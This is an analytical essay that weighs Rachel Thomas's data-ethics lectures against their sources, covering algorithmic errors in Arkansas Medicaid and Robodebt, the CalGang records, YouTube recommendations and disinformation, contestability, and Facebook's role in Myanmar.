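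Correct code would not have changed the state's budget decisions. Arkansas moved to a different system in 2019, and De Liban told The Markup (*Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?*, 2020) that the new system removed about 30% of the people who had previously been eligible. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the lawyers' side, adds that many of them lost their care before they could appeal. A fast way to correct mistakes does much less for people whom the software processed correctly under a harsh rule than for people whom it processed wrongly.

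Thomas also used the case to show how people avoid responsibility. She said that the algorithm's creator blamed the policymakers, who could in turn blame the engineers. She linked this to the researcher danah boyd's observation that people have long used bureaucracy to evade responsibility, and that algorithmic systems often extend bureaucracy. Fries did call the state's rollout "really stupid", because officials had ignored his advice to phase in the cuts and let staff adjust the results. But Thomas went too far in saying that nobody took responsibility. The vendor's president called the cerebral palsy problem "an error on our part", and a state official wrote in an internal email that compensating people felt like the right thing to do.

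She was hard on Fries for one remark. In her version, an interviewer asked him whether people should get an explanation for a cut, and he replied that he should probably dust under his bed too. The interviewer, Lecher, had asked whether Fries's group should find a way to communicate how the system works. Fries said it probably should, made the remark about dusting, and later explained that he thought the job belonged to whoever put the system into use, which in this case was the state. The joke was still a poor one, but his position would be reasonable if the state understood the software, and Arkansas did not understand it.

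### Gang members, tenants and other errors in databases

Software can also work as designed on false records. Thomas gave the example of a Californian police database of suspected gang members, in which an auditor found 42 babies under the age of one, 28 of them marked as having admitted to being in a gang. The figures are right, but *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (California State Auditor, 2016) describes these people as "supposedly" under one when police entered them, so many may be adults or teenagers with the wrong birth date.

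Thomas added that police put people into the database and never take them out. The rule required a record to be deleted after five years unless police had added new grounds for suspicion. The auditor found more than 600 people whose deletion dates broke this rule. More than 250 of them had records that would have stayed for over a century, so Thomas's description was close to the truth for at least those people.

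A programmer could find all the babies with one line of code, but other errors are harder to detect. When the auditor compared the records of 100 people with the underlying police files, she found no adequate reason for 13 of them to be in the database. One sheriff's office had listed a man for admitting gang membership while being booked into jail, but the file showed he had denied it. No automatic check would have caught that error, because the entry looked normal.

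The man could have caught it himself if he had known about it. Since 2014 California had required police to notify most young people and their parents before adding the young person to the database. Two police departments failed to do this properly for more than 70% of the 129 juvenile records the auditor examined, and the notices they did send gave too little information for a family to dispute the claim. Few families did dispute it, and an agency could easily mistake the lack of challenges for evidence that its records were accurate.

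Thomas's other example was credit reports. She cited a US Federal Trade Commission study in which 26% of people had at least one mistake in their files and 5% had errors that could be devastating. She then described a public radio reporter whose background check wrongly showed firearms convictions when he tried to rent a flat. He found out only because the landlord told him, which Thomas thought most landlords would not do. He made dozens of calls to get the error corrected, but had no success until he said he was a reporter and would be writing about it.

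### A fast way to find and fix mistakes

Thomas concluded from these cases that anyone building such a system should have a way to identify and address mistakes quickly enough to limit the damage. All software can have bugs, so a team should plan a remedy before it has proof of one.

In Arkansas, the diabetes error could probably have been found with little work. If leaving out diabetes harmed 19% of beneficiaries, a checker who recalculated 20 randomly chosen cases with the intended version of the algorithm would have had about a 98.5% chance of including at least one affected person (1 − 0.81²⁰). The court case took hundreds of hours of legal work to find the same error. The cerebral palsy error affected fewer people, so a checker would have needed a larger sample or some cases chosen for each major diagnosis.

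An appeal can correct one person's result, but according to Tech Policy Press, the algorithm stays the same when someone wins, and the next person has to appeal again. Arkansas officials once suggested by email that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the coding error. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department itself had not noticed. A good process would treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a software bug and include a search for everyone else with the same problem.

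Thomas thought that agencies often leave out error checks and appeals because these cost money, and many agencies adopt algorithms to save money rather than to make better decisions. People also tend to assume that a computer is objective, and an employee is unlikely to get fired for agreeing with it. Fries defended the formula by arguing that states have limited money for care and that a tested formula shares it out better than individual judgment does. Arkansas called its old system arbitrary, though recipients said there was little evidence of that. Even if Fries is right, some of the money the formula saves has to be spent on checking it.

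Nebraska is now having a similar argument over tools from the same interRAI family. According to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026), nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities have lost funding. Nebraska's DHHS (2026) defends interRAI as standardised and validated. But two mental health professionals, both parents of people in the program, say officials made typing errors when copying the table that helps determine funding (Bamer, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*, 2026). Validation of the original tool would not detect such errors. In one of the professionals' examples, a person could lose nearly $68,000 of needed support.

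Nebraska has some of what Thomas asked for. Any assessment that lowers a person's funding tier automatically gets a second review, and the department says it can correct and rescore assessments. However, if the reviewer uses the same faulty table, the result will be the same. People also need to know what they are disputing. In a petition published by the National Health Law Program (2026), a Nebraskan alleges that the notice about his recalculated budget gave neither the dollar amount nor the previous level. The state has asked for bids for an outside review and expects the report next spring, but it has refused to pause reductions in the meantime.

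### How a watch-time target can reward distrust

The lecture's other main subject was disinformation, and Thomas approached it partly through her argument about metrics. YouTube's early recommendation system aimed to maximise watch time, on the theory that people who watched more were happier. Thomas relied on an account by Chaslot, who had worked on the system and later founded AlgoTransparency, a nonprofit that tracks its recommendations. He argued that maximising watch time favours videos that tell viewers the rest of the media is lying, because people who believe this spend more of their time on YouTube.

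An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a typical viewer spends 40 minutes a day on newspapers and television. A ten-minute video convinces one viewer in fifty that those sources lie, and each of them moves 20 of those minutes to YouTube. Over a month, each convinced viewer adds 600 minutes of watch time, an average of 12 minutes for every person who saw the video. The distrust therefore adds more watch time than the ten-minute video itself.

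Whether the software would learn this depends on how it credits recommendations for later viewing. A system that counted only the minutes immediately after a recommendation would miss nearly all of that viewing. It could still drift in the same direction, because the converts watch 40 minutes a day instead of 20 and supply twice as much data about what people like to watch. Their tastes would then have more influence on what the system offers to others. Nobody at YouTube has to intend this, and the software does not need to understand what the video is about.

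Thomas's evidence that something of the kind was happening was a chart by Chaslot. It plotted each video's views against the number of channels from which YouTube recommended it. One video stood far away from the rest, a piece by the Russian state broadcaster Russia Today about the Mueller report, the American inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Thomas said the chart strongly suggested that Russia Today had "perhaps" gamed the algorithm. (The machine-made transcript has "gained".)

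The chart is good evidence that YouTube recommended the video unusually widely. It is weaker evidence that Russia Today gamed the system, since a video on the biggest political story of the moment might interest the audiences of many channels anyway. To show manipulation, one would want to know what Russia Today did differently from other broadcasters covering the same report. The chart is also weak evidence that the watch-time target was responsible, because a system with a different target could have produced the same outlier.

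When she launched CADE, Thomas wrote that major platforms had been shown to promote conspiracy theories disproportionately, "helping radicalize people" into views such as white supremacy. Chaslot's counts help test whether YouTube promotes conspiracy theories disproportionately, but testing whether its recommendations radicalize people requires knowing what viewers would have watched anyway. Suppose 100 people watch an extreme video and 70 of them arrive by clicking a recommendation. If 60 of those 70 already subscribe to the channel, the recommendation has introduced at most ten people to it, and the other 60 might have found the video by themselves.

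Thomas knew that researchers disagreed about the role of recommendation systems. The reading list for *Lesson 1* of her own ethics course assigns Chaslot's article and refers students to Rebecca Lewis for an opposing view. The lecture gave only Chaslot's side. The mechanism he describes is plausible and gives a company good reason to examine its target, but counts of recommendations cannot show how many people those recommendations radicalised.

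### Campaigns, business models and intent

Disinformation, as Thomas defined it, is usually an organised campaign rather than a single false post, and it often contains some truth. In 2016 a Facebook group called Heart of Texas announced a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston and told people to come armed. Another group announced a counter-protest in support of religious freedom. Real Americans with sincere beliefs came to both, and months later it emerged that Russian trolls had organised both. A fact-checker might have found nothing false in either announcement except the organiser's identity.

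A more recent Russian operation worked in six African countries and often posed as local news. It hired local people as reporters, and much of its output was about sport, culture and the weather. It also encouraged readers to join groups on WhatsApp and Telegram. Moving between services lets a campaign exploit differences in their rules, and no single company sees all of it.

Thomas claimed that the major platforms often promote disinformation unintentionally, through their design, their recommendation systems and ultimately their business models. They earn money by holding people's attention and influencing their behaviour, and outrageous material holds attention well. She quoted the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's description of platforms as "structurally at war with themselves", because the qualities that make content unacceptable also make it spread. She thought companies could take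 advertising too far, but did not think it was bad in itself.

This explains YouTube better than it explains some of her other examples. Thomas also mentioned dozens of lynchings in India after false rumours about kidnappers circulated on WhatsApp. The rumours spread in private messages, so no recommendation system was choosing them to increase watch time. DiResta's workshop talk fits such cases better. According to the summary in *Disinformation* (Thomas, 2020), DiResta treats disinformation as a problem of the whole ecosystem rather than of one software feature, and surveys possible laws on advertising, competition and privacy. On that view, changing YouTube's target would be worthwhile but would leave much of the problem unsolved.

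A student asked how much of the harm was deliberate. Thomas answered that most of it wasn't, but that people are still responsible for carelessness, and that at some point putting profit above known harm might count as intentional. Chaslot told the workshop that people in France had raised concerns in 2006 and 2017 about YouTube promoting paedophilia, and that the company failed to act until 2019, after a New York Times article and the loss of major advertisers. Such a problem may begin unintentionally, but "unintended" is a poor description of the years after somebody has reported it.

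### Machine-written comments

Thomas also expected AI to make disinformation campaigns much larger. She showed students an online argument about American defence spending, then revealed that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released about a year earlier, had written every comment. Her main precedent was from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The data scientist Jeff Kao found that fewer than 4% were truly unique, and that more than 99% of the unique ones supported keeping the rule.

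Many of the others came from a campaign that filled in a template, choosing among phrases such as "Washington bureaucrats" and "so-called experts". With ten gaps and five choices for each, a template can produce nearly 10 million different comments, but an analyst can recognise them because they draw on the same pool of phrases. A language model can write each comment afresh, so Thomas thought a campaign using a sophisticated model would be virtually impossible to catch. That is a fair conclusion about the text alone, but investigators could still look at when the comments arrived and which accounts or addresses sent them.

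The episode shows how easily someone can flood a public consultation, but it doesn't show that the flood changed anyone's mind or the FCC's decision. The 99% isn't a reliable measure of public opinion either. As Thomas noted, plenty of real people use templates to write to officials, and counting only unique comments leaves them out. Her worry that volume can drown people out is better founded, because fake comments can do that without persuading anyone. An official who can't tell which comments are real may stop reading them.

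One remedy she mentioned was digital signatures, which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had proposed as a way to prove where a document or recording came from. They could help the dissidents the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had described, who risk their lives to publish evidence of abuses and then hear that their photographs are fake. Signatures would do little about Russia Today, which publishes under its own name, because they don't prove that a statement is true.

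### Moderation and the people it gets wrong

Thomas did not expect companies to solve these problems voluntarily. She wanted both laws and ethical behaviour within the industry. She compared Facebook's slow response to warnings about Myanmar with its response in Germany, which had passed a hate speech law with fines of up to 50 million euros. By Thomas's account, Facebook hired 1,200 people there in under a year. She said she was not recommending the German law, only showing that a credible threat of a large fine gets results.

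However, the number of people hired does not measure how well they moderated. If a company is fined heavily for leaving up an illegal post but not for deleting a lawful one, its safest policy is to delete anything doubtful, which can remove more illegal posts but also more lawful ones.

Thomas addressed the second sort in July 2020, on a panel about whether algorithms could deal with false information about COVID-19. *Can Algorithms Tackle the ‘Infodemic’?* (Omaar, 2020) lists her alongside Sarah T. Roberts, a professor of information studies at UCLA. Roberts argued that software lacks the cultural and historical understanding to judge content well, and that there are too few people to watch every live stream. Broadband Breakfast's *Algorithms Can Assist With the ‘Infodemic’, But Have Limitations* (2020) quotes Thomas calling the platforms "overly opaque", which she said was frustrating for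 users "that are wrongly tamped down".

A person whose post disappears without explanation has much the same problem as a patient in Arkansas, though usually with far less at stake. Both need to know what rule the system applied and to reach someone who can reverse the result. Thomas had told her students in the spring that platforms are not neutral, because they write the rules and decide how to enforce them, and that this was "an uncomfortable amount of power for private companies to have". When she released her full course that August, she put disinformation first and bias second (Thomas, 2020, *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course*).

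## The 2021 talk on AI and power, published in 2023

Thomas made power her main subject in a 20-minute talk at Queensland University of Technology in late 2021. She published an edited transcript in May 2023 as *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (2023), because friends with no earlier interest in AI ethics had begun asking her questions after new chatbots were released. She republished the text in July as *AI and Power* (2023). The talk predates ChatGPT, so none of its cases involves a chatbot.

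Thomas started from two ideas that had already received wide attention. One was explainability, which means having a computer give reasons for its output. The other was fairness, which here means checking whether a system is less accurate for some groups than for others. She considered both important, but thought some computer scientists and journalists assumed that any system with these qualities must be ethical.

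### What a refused borrower needs

Thomas illustrated explainability with the example of a person who is denied a loan. The applicant asks why, but in Thomas's view the underlying question is what they could change to get a loan in future. She took this idea, called actionable recourse, from the researcher Berk Ustun.

Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and two for every year of credit history, subtracts two for every $1,000 of card debt, and lends to anyone with 45 points. An applicant with an income of $40,000, five years of history and $6,000 of debt gets 38. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with nine years of history, but she could only wait for that. It would help her more to learn that paying off $3,500 of the debt would bring her to 45.

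Thomas's work on metrics suggests how such advice can go wrong. If the applicant pays off the card with money borrowed from a relative, her score rises but she owes as much as before. The lender has to recommend changes that make repayment more likely, not just changes that raise the score.

Thomas also applied the term to Tammy Dobbs, the Arkansas woman whose hours of care an algorithm had cut. This stretches the term, because Dobbs could not change her cerebral palsy and nobody should have expected her to change anything. She needed the state to change its decision, which is recourse in the ordinary sense. A company could give every customer it refuses a useful list of things to improve and still have no way to correct its own mistakes.

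To deal with mistakes, Thomas recommended contestability, which means designing a system from the start so that people can question its results. She said designers too often assume that everything will work, then add something on at the end when errors appear. She liked the wording of the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards under which companies should offer a "meaningful opportunity for timely appeal".

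Thomas's example of a meaningless appeal is a French case from a Human Rights Watch report. An algorithm for food benefits made errors in at least 60,000 cases. One woman's case manager agreed that she deserved the benefits, but had no power to restore them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine* (2025), a talk to Swarthmore College alumni, Thomas gave an example of appeals that come too late. Some older Americans on Medicare Advantage insurance plans lose care because of an algorithm, and their health may get worse or they may die before they finish an appeal.

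### Harmful even when it works

Thomas's other main claim was that equal accuracy is not enough if the use is unjust. Gender Shades had shown that commercial face software failed most often on dark-skinned women, and some people concluded that companies only needed more pictures of them. Thomas answered that police in several American cities had used facial recognition to identify black people protesting against police racism. She called this unethical "whether or not it works".

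Suppose police photograph 1,000 peaceful protesters. A poor system names 600 of them correctly, gives the wrong name for 100 and finds no match for the rest. A perfect system names all 1,000, which spares up to 100 people a false match but gives the police the names of 400 more protesters. If the harm is that the police have those names, more accurate software increases it.

The argument is strongest for peaceful protesters. Thomas did not discuss a case where police are looking for one person who injured somebody in the crowd, and there the police have a better case. But it would depend on what limits the law puts on a search, and error rates could not decide it. Thomas wanted her audience to ask similar questions. She quoted Timnit Gebru, who asks whether a task should exist and who will use it on whom, and the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who advises asking how a system shifts power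 instead of whether it is fair.

Thomas was already moving this way in a 2020 lecture, where she told students to ask first whether they should be doing a project at all. She described a deliberately absurd paper about turning elderly people into nutritious slurry by a process that was fair, accountable and transparent. She also mentioned researchers who had studied how to identify protesters wearing scarves, hats or sunglasses. By her account, they said it had never occurred to them that "bad guys" would use the work.

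### Robodebt

Thomas gave several reasons why machine learning often centralises power. It is cheap to use on a massive scale, it can repeat the same error for everyone it processes, and organisations often introduce it with no way to appeal. It also lets them shift blame to the system. She also cited feedback loops and the amplification of bias, which she had been discussing since 2018.

Her example of scale was Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that told people they had been overpaid welfare benefits and demanded the money back. A royal commission reported on it in July 2023, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the report's overview. The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the yearly earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone could not explain a difference, the software spread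 the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. But by law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

In a hypothetical example, a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, she appears to have been overpaid $400 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. She owes nothing, but the agency asks her for $5,200 and could add a 10% penalty.

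Thomas called Robodebt's growth a disturbing pattern in machine learning, but Robodebt averaged salaries, which involves no learning from data. The case still supports her argument about automation, which does not depend on how sophisticated the software is.

She said that the number of debts rose 50-fold, from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Both 20,000 figures appear in the commission's overview, but neither is a count of debts. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, and in late 2016 the agency began sending out 20,000 notifications a week. Only some of those reviews and notifications led to debts.

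The overview allows a rough estimate of the increase in debts. By 27 January 2017, about 20 weeks after the full launch, the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. That is about 5,000 a week, or 13 times the old rate if every manual review had produced a debt. The true multiple was probably higher, because some reviews must have found nothing and some of the new debts did not rely on averaging.

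The scale also changed whom the agency pursued. Officers had previously chosen the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace and 43 weeks at the new one. The commission thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money, so the cheaper process was mainly reaching people who owed little or nothing.

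Robodebt is an awkward case for contestability because people could object from the beginning by correcting the figures online. But they had to prove what they had earned as much as five years earlier, and the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to force people online. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 trials, and many letters went to old addresses. If someone didn't reply, the agency averaged their income and raised the debt.

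A designer could therefore follow Thomas's advice to build in disagreement and still produce something like Robodebt. Much depends on who has to prove what and what happens to a person who never answers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, plain explanations of how the process works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them. It also recommended that the agency pause recovery while a person disputes a debt, where the law allows.

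The commission's account fits less well with the idea that automation lets people evade responsibility. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely stating that how income was assessed would not change. Officials could have done that for a scheme run entirely by hand, but the software made an unlawful policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people.

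Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by January 2017, but the Robodebt scheme continued until 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000. Thomas said in 2025 that the government had resolved individual cases before they could reach a higher court and attract attention. Questions about individual responsibility continued long after the scheme ended, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concerns six people whom the royal commission had referred for investigation.

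### "Humans are biased too"

When Thomas taught this material, people often pointed out that humans make mistakes and are biased too. Miller (2018) made the same objection in the Harvard Business Review article *Want Less-Biased Decisions?*, complaining that critics seldom ask how well an institution would do without its algorithm. Miller described five studies in which algorithms did better than people. Automated mortgage systems predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and approved more applicants, especially from underserved groups. A software company's screening program was more favorable than its recruiters to candidates without referrals or prestigious degrees. A child welfare tool in Allegheny weighed biases less badly than human screeners did.

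In the other two studies, researchers estimated what an algorithm would have achieved. One found that New York could jail up to 41.9% fewer people before trial without increasing crime, and reduce racial disparities. The other found that companies would do better with directors chosen by an algorithm. These studies are weaker evidence because they do not show what happens when judges and shareholders have to work with the results.

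Miller's examples show that software trained on a biased history can be less biased than the people it replaces. Anyone who compares algorithms only with perfection needs to address these examples. But Miller also claimed that the algorithms had improved every outcome "we care about". The article opens with the critics' charge that algorithms are opaque, biased and unaccountable, then addresses only bias. None of the five studies, as Miller describes them, examined whether a person who got a wrong decision could have it changed.

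Thomas objected to this omission in a reply that August and returned to the subject in her 2020 lecture. She did not dispute that people are biased. She told students about research showing that doctors who saw identical files were less likely to recommend a helpful heart procedure for black patients, and that sellers quoted black buyers $700 more for a used car. But she argued that replacing a person with a program also changes other things. People can defer to the computer, there can be no way to appeal, and one error may reach everybody.

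She illustrated this with a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. A student with bipolar disorder wanted a summer job bagging groceries, but every store he tried used the same psychological test and rejected him. Suppose ten employers each have a recruiter who wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, and the recruiters judge independently. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the employers all switch to one program that wrongly rejects 20%, they make a third fewer mistakes, but one good applicant in five cannot get a job with any of them. Real recruiters share prejudices, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a comparison of average error rates, which is what Miller asks for, would not show it at all.

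One advantage of identical errors is that a single correction can fix them all. A student suggested in 2020 that a sentencing algorithm might be easier to adjust than a biased judge who stays in the job for decades. Thomas was hesitant, because the people in charge still have to want the change. Robodebt is evidence for her concern, since the government defended it for years after the errors were public. It also allows the comparison with the earlier system that Miller demands. Officers used to check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details, and the automated version did worse because it left these steps out.

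### Myanmar and the people who gave warning

Thomas argued that the people most affected by a system often recognise its problems first but have no effective way to raise the alarm. Her gravest example was Facebook's role in Myanmar. Beginning in August 2017, attacks by the army and Buddhist mobs there drove nearly 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. People had warned Facebook's executives in 2013, 2014 and 2015 that users were inciting violence on the platform. One compared the role Facebook could play to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide. Facebook had two Burmese-speaking contractors at the start of 2015 and hired two more that year.

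The warnings are good evidence that people close to the problem saw it early. They are weaker evidence that the people most affected did, because the one witness Thomas quoted in 2021 was a technology entrepreneur based in Myanmar, and Thomas did not say whether any of the people who gave warnings were Rohingya. Warnings that come true are also easier to remember than those that don't, but a company with two Burmese speakers could not have told them apart at the time.

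Thomas said that in 2018 the UN found Facebook had played a "determining role" in the genocide. The phrase comes from remarks to reporters that March by Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN fact-finding mission. According to TRT World's *UN investigators cite Facebook role in Rohingya crisis* (2018), he was describing social media in Myanmar, which in practice meant Facebook, and he said it had contributed to public "acrimony and dissension and conflict".

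The mission was more cautious in its written report to the UN Human Rights Council in August. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and the company's response as "slow and ineffective". It called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, a question it had not settled. The mission concluded that there was enough information to investigate and prosecute senior military officials, but it did not rule that genocide had taken place.

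Later findings are closer to what Thomas said. The UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar studied the posts in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). It concluded that coordinated campaigns on Facebook played an important role in spreading hatred of the Rohingya before and during the atrocities of 2017, according to DVB (2026). On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, AFP reports in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), includes a section on a military network on Facebook in its evidence of hate speech. However, the defendant was a state, and proof that an army used Facebook does not establish how much violence the company could have prevented.

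### Present harm and existential risk

In the May 2023 post, Thomas argues that explainability and fairness are insufficient. She does not mention human extinction or a loss of human control, though the phrase "real risk" in the title sounds like an answer to people who worry about extinction. The July version dropped that phrase from the title and named explainability and fairness in its subtitle.

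Thomas came closer to the subject in 2020, when a student asked whether AI ethics was a first-world problem compared with war and poverty. She said that the ethics of whether computers might become sentient was "not my focus at all", and that her center asked "how are people being harmed now?" She was explaining what she chose to work on, and did not address how likely a future catastrophe is. Sentience is also separate from extinction, since a system could be dangerous without feeling anything. In 2025 she again said she was less interested in machine consciousness, and that she disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it makes people picture humanoid robots.

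A person who fears an AI takeover could accept every case in the 2021 talk and reject only its title. The damage Robodebt did isn't evidence of how likely a later disaster is. If anything, a government that took more than three years to stop a faulty averaging rule gives little reason to think it could control something far more capable. Some remedies, such as outside audits and clear responsibility for shutting a system down, would help with both current harms and a takeover. But recourse comes after a decision has done some harm and can work only if that harm is reversible, so safeguards against an irreversible catastrophe would have to be in place beforehand.

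People had asked Thomas over the years whether it was dangerous for fast.ai to make AI accessible to more people. She thought the question assumed that billion-dollar companies were more ethical owners of the technology. She considered it more dangerous for a small, homogeneous group to build things that affect the whole world. Her argument is persuasive for what fast.ai taught. One student, a Canadian goat farmer, used heat sensors and deep learning to detect udder infections before they were visible. The argument is less persuasive for a system that could help somebody carry out a serious attack, because distrust of the companies doesn't justify trusting everyone else with such a system.

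### The 2025 talk on medicine

By 2025 Thomas was working on a doctorate related to autoimmunity. In *AI & medicine* (2025), the edited transcript of a 29-minute talk, she was hopeful about software that predicts protein shapes, searches for new drugs or detects disease in eye images. She then gave almost the same list of ways machine learning centralises power, again using Dobbs and Robodebt, with its 20,000 debts a week, as examples. She discussed patients whose doctors do not believe them instead of the protesters and Myanmar.

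Her main case was Ilene Ruhoy, a neurologist who knew something was wrong with her. Doctors told her she was stressed and anxious, and by the time she got a brain scan, she had a tumour seven centimetres across. Thomas cited research in which almost one in three patients with brain tumours had to see doctors at least five times before getting an accurate diagnosis. Even a program that reads scans perfectly can't help a patient whose doctor won't order a scan. And if such patients are recorded as anxious, a program that learns from those records may repeat the mistake, which is the measurement bias Thomas had taught in 2020.

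Thomas wanted patients to have more say in both research and software. She admired a survey of about 4,000 patients on more than 150 treatments, whose lead author had long COVID and a doctorate in pharmacology. A survey like this can find treatments that researchers have overlooked, but it can't show that they work, because some patients would have improved anyway. When someone in the Swarthmore audience asked how to include patients' experience in training data, Thomas said she had not yet seen an example that everyone should follow and planned to spend at least the next decade thinking about it.

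Another questioner asked who should be responsible for making medical AI fair. Thomas thought that both a system's creators and the government using it should bear some responsibility, but warned that when responsibility is shared, often nobody takes it. She said that many of these systems start from a decision not to provide enough care or housing, then use an algorithm to divide what there is. Sometimes "people just need more care", which more efficient software can't provide.
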